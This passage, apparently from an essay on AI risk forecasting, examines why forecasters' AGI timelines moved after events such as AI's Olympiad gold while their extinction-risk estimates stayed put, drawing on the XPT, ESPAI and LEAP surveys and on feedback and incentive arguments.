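The bottom row depends on two people who moved down, so it is weak evidence about experts. There is much stronger evidence for the overall pattern that newcomers to the arguments change their estimates while people who have heard them before hardly do, which also fits the XPT. Familiarity had no clear link with people's initial estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with a more worried group.

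Some respondents who appeared not to change their estimates may have done so, because they chose from seven ranges and someone who went from 42% to 58% would have stayed in the same one. The median jumped from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the mean rose by only six points. The same effect doubled ESPAI's median. The rise itself may also be unreliable, because Soares is one of the study's two authors, people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening.

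If the pattern holds more widely, ESPAI's respondents should change their estimates fairly easily, because most of them have given the subject only limited thought. That counts against the idea that stubbornness kept their risk estimates the same. More likely, most of them came up with a number on the spot, and a similar group came up with similar numbers a year later.

### Why might dates move more easily?

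Forecasters can regularly check their predictions about what AI can do against events. The XPT's superforecasters expected AI to win gold in the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, 25 years before their AGI date of 2060. AI won gold in 2025, so a forecaster who kept the same gap would now predict AGI in 2050. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters predicted 2047, using a different definition of AGI. They may not have reasoned this way, but they could see that the earlier timeline was wrong.

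ESPAI fits this explanation less well, because researchers' dates for individual tasks hardly moved when their AGI date did. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. The share who said that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it was also lower, at 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 67% in 2016. The 2023 round took place in the autumn after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and researchers' general impression of those systems may have affected their AGI dates more than their expectations for individual tasks did.

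No observation so far can test a forecast of extinction in the same way. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100, the AI experts' median of 3% implies a 99.6% chance of surviving the first ten years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 99.95%. Ten years of survival would therefore be only about 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' view as on the experts', which is too small a difference to justify changing anyone's mind. The Olympiad gold was far more informative, since the experts had thought it almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

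Forecasters could look for smaller signs of danger instead, such as the break-ins of 2026, but they disagree about what those signs mean. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

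Forecasters also have little incentive to revise their estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the XPT's participants on near-term questions, but it can't score forecasts of extinction by 2100 until 2100, and if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to be rewarded. Someone who cared only about her score would have no reason to spend time revising that estimate and could safely leave it at zero.

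AI Impacts, however, pays ESPAI respondents $50 for taking part, regardless of how accurate their answers about dates or risks are, so a difference in payment can't explain why the dates moved and the risk estimates didn't. Reputation may still play a part. Colleagues can now see that a researcher who told them in 2021 that machines wouldn't do competition mathematics for decades was wrong, but events haven't yet shown anyone to be wrong about extinction.
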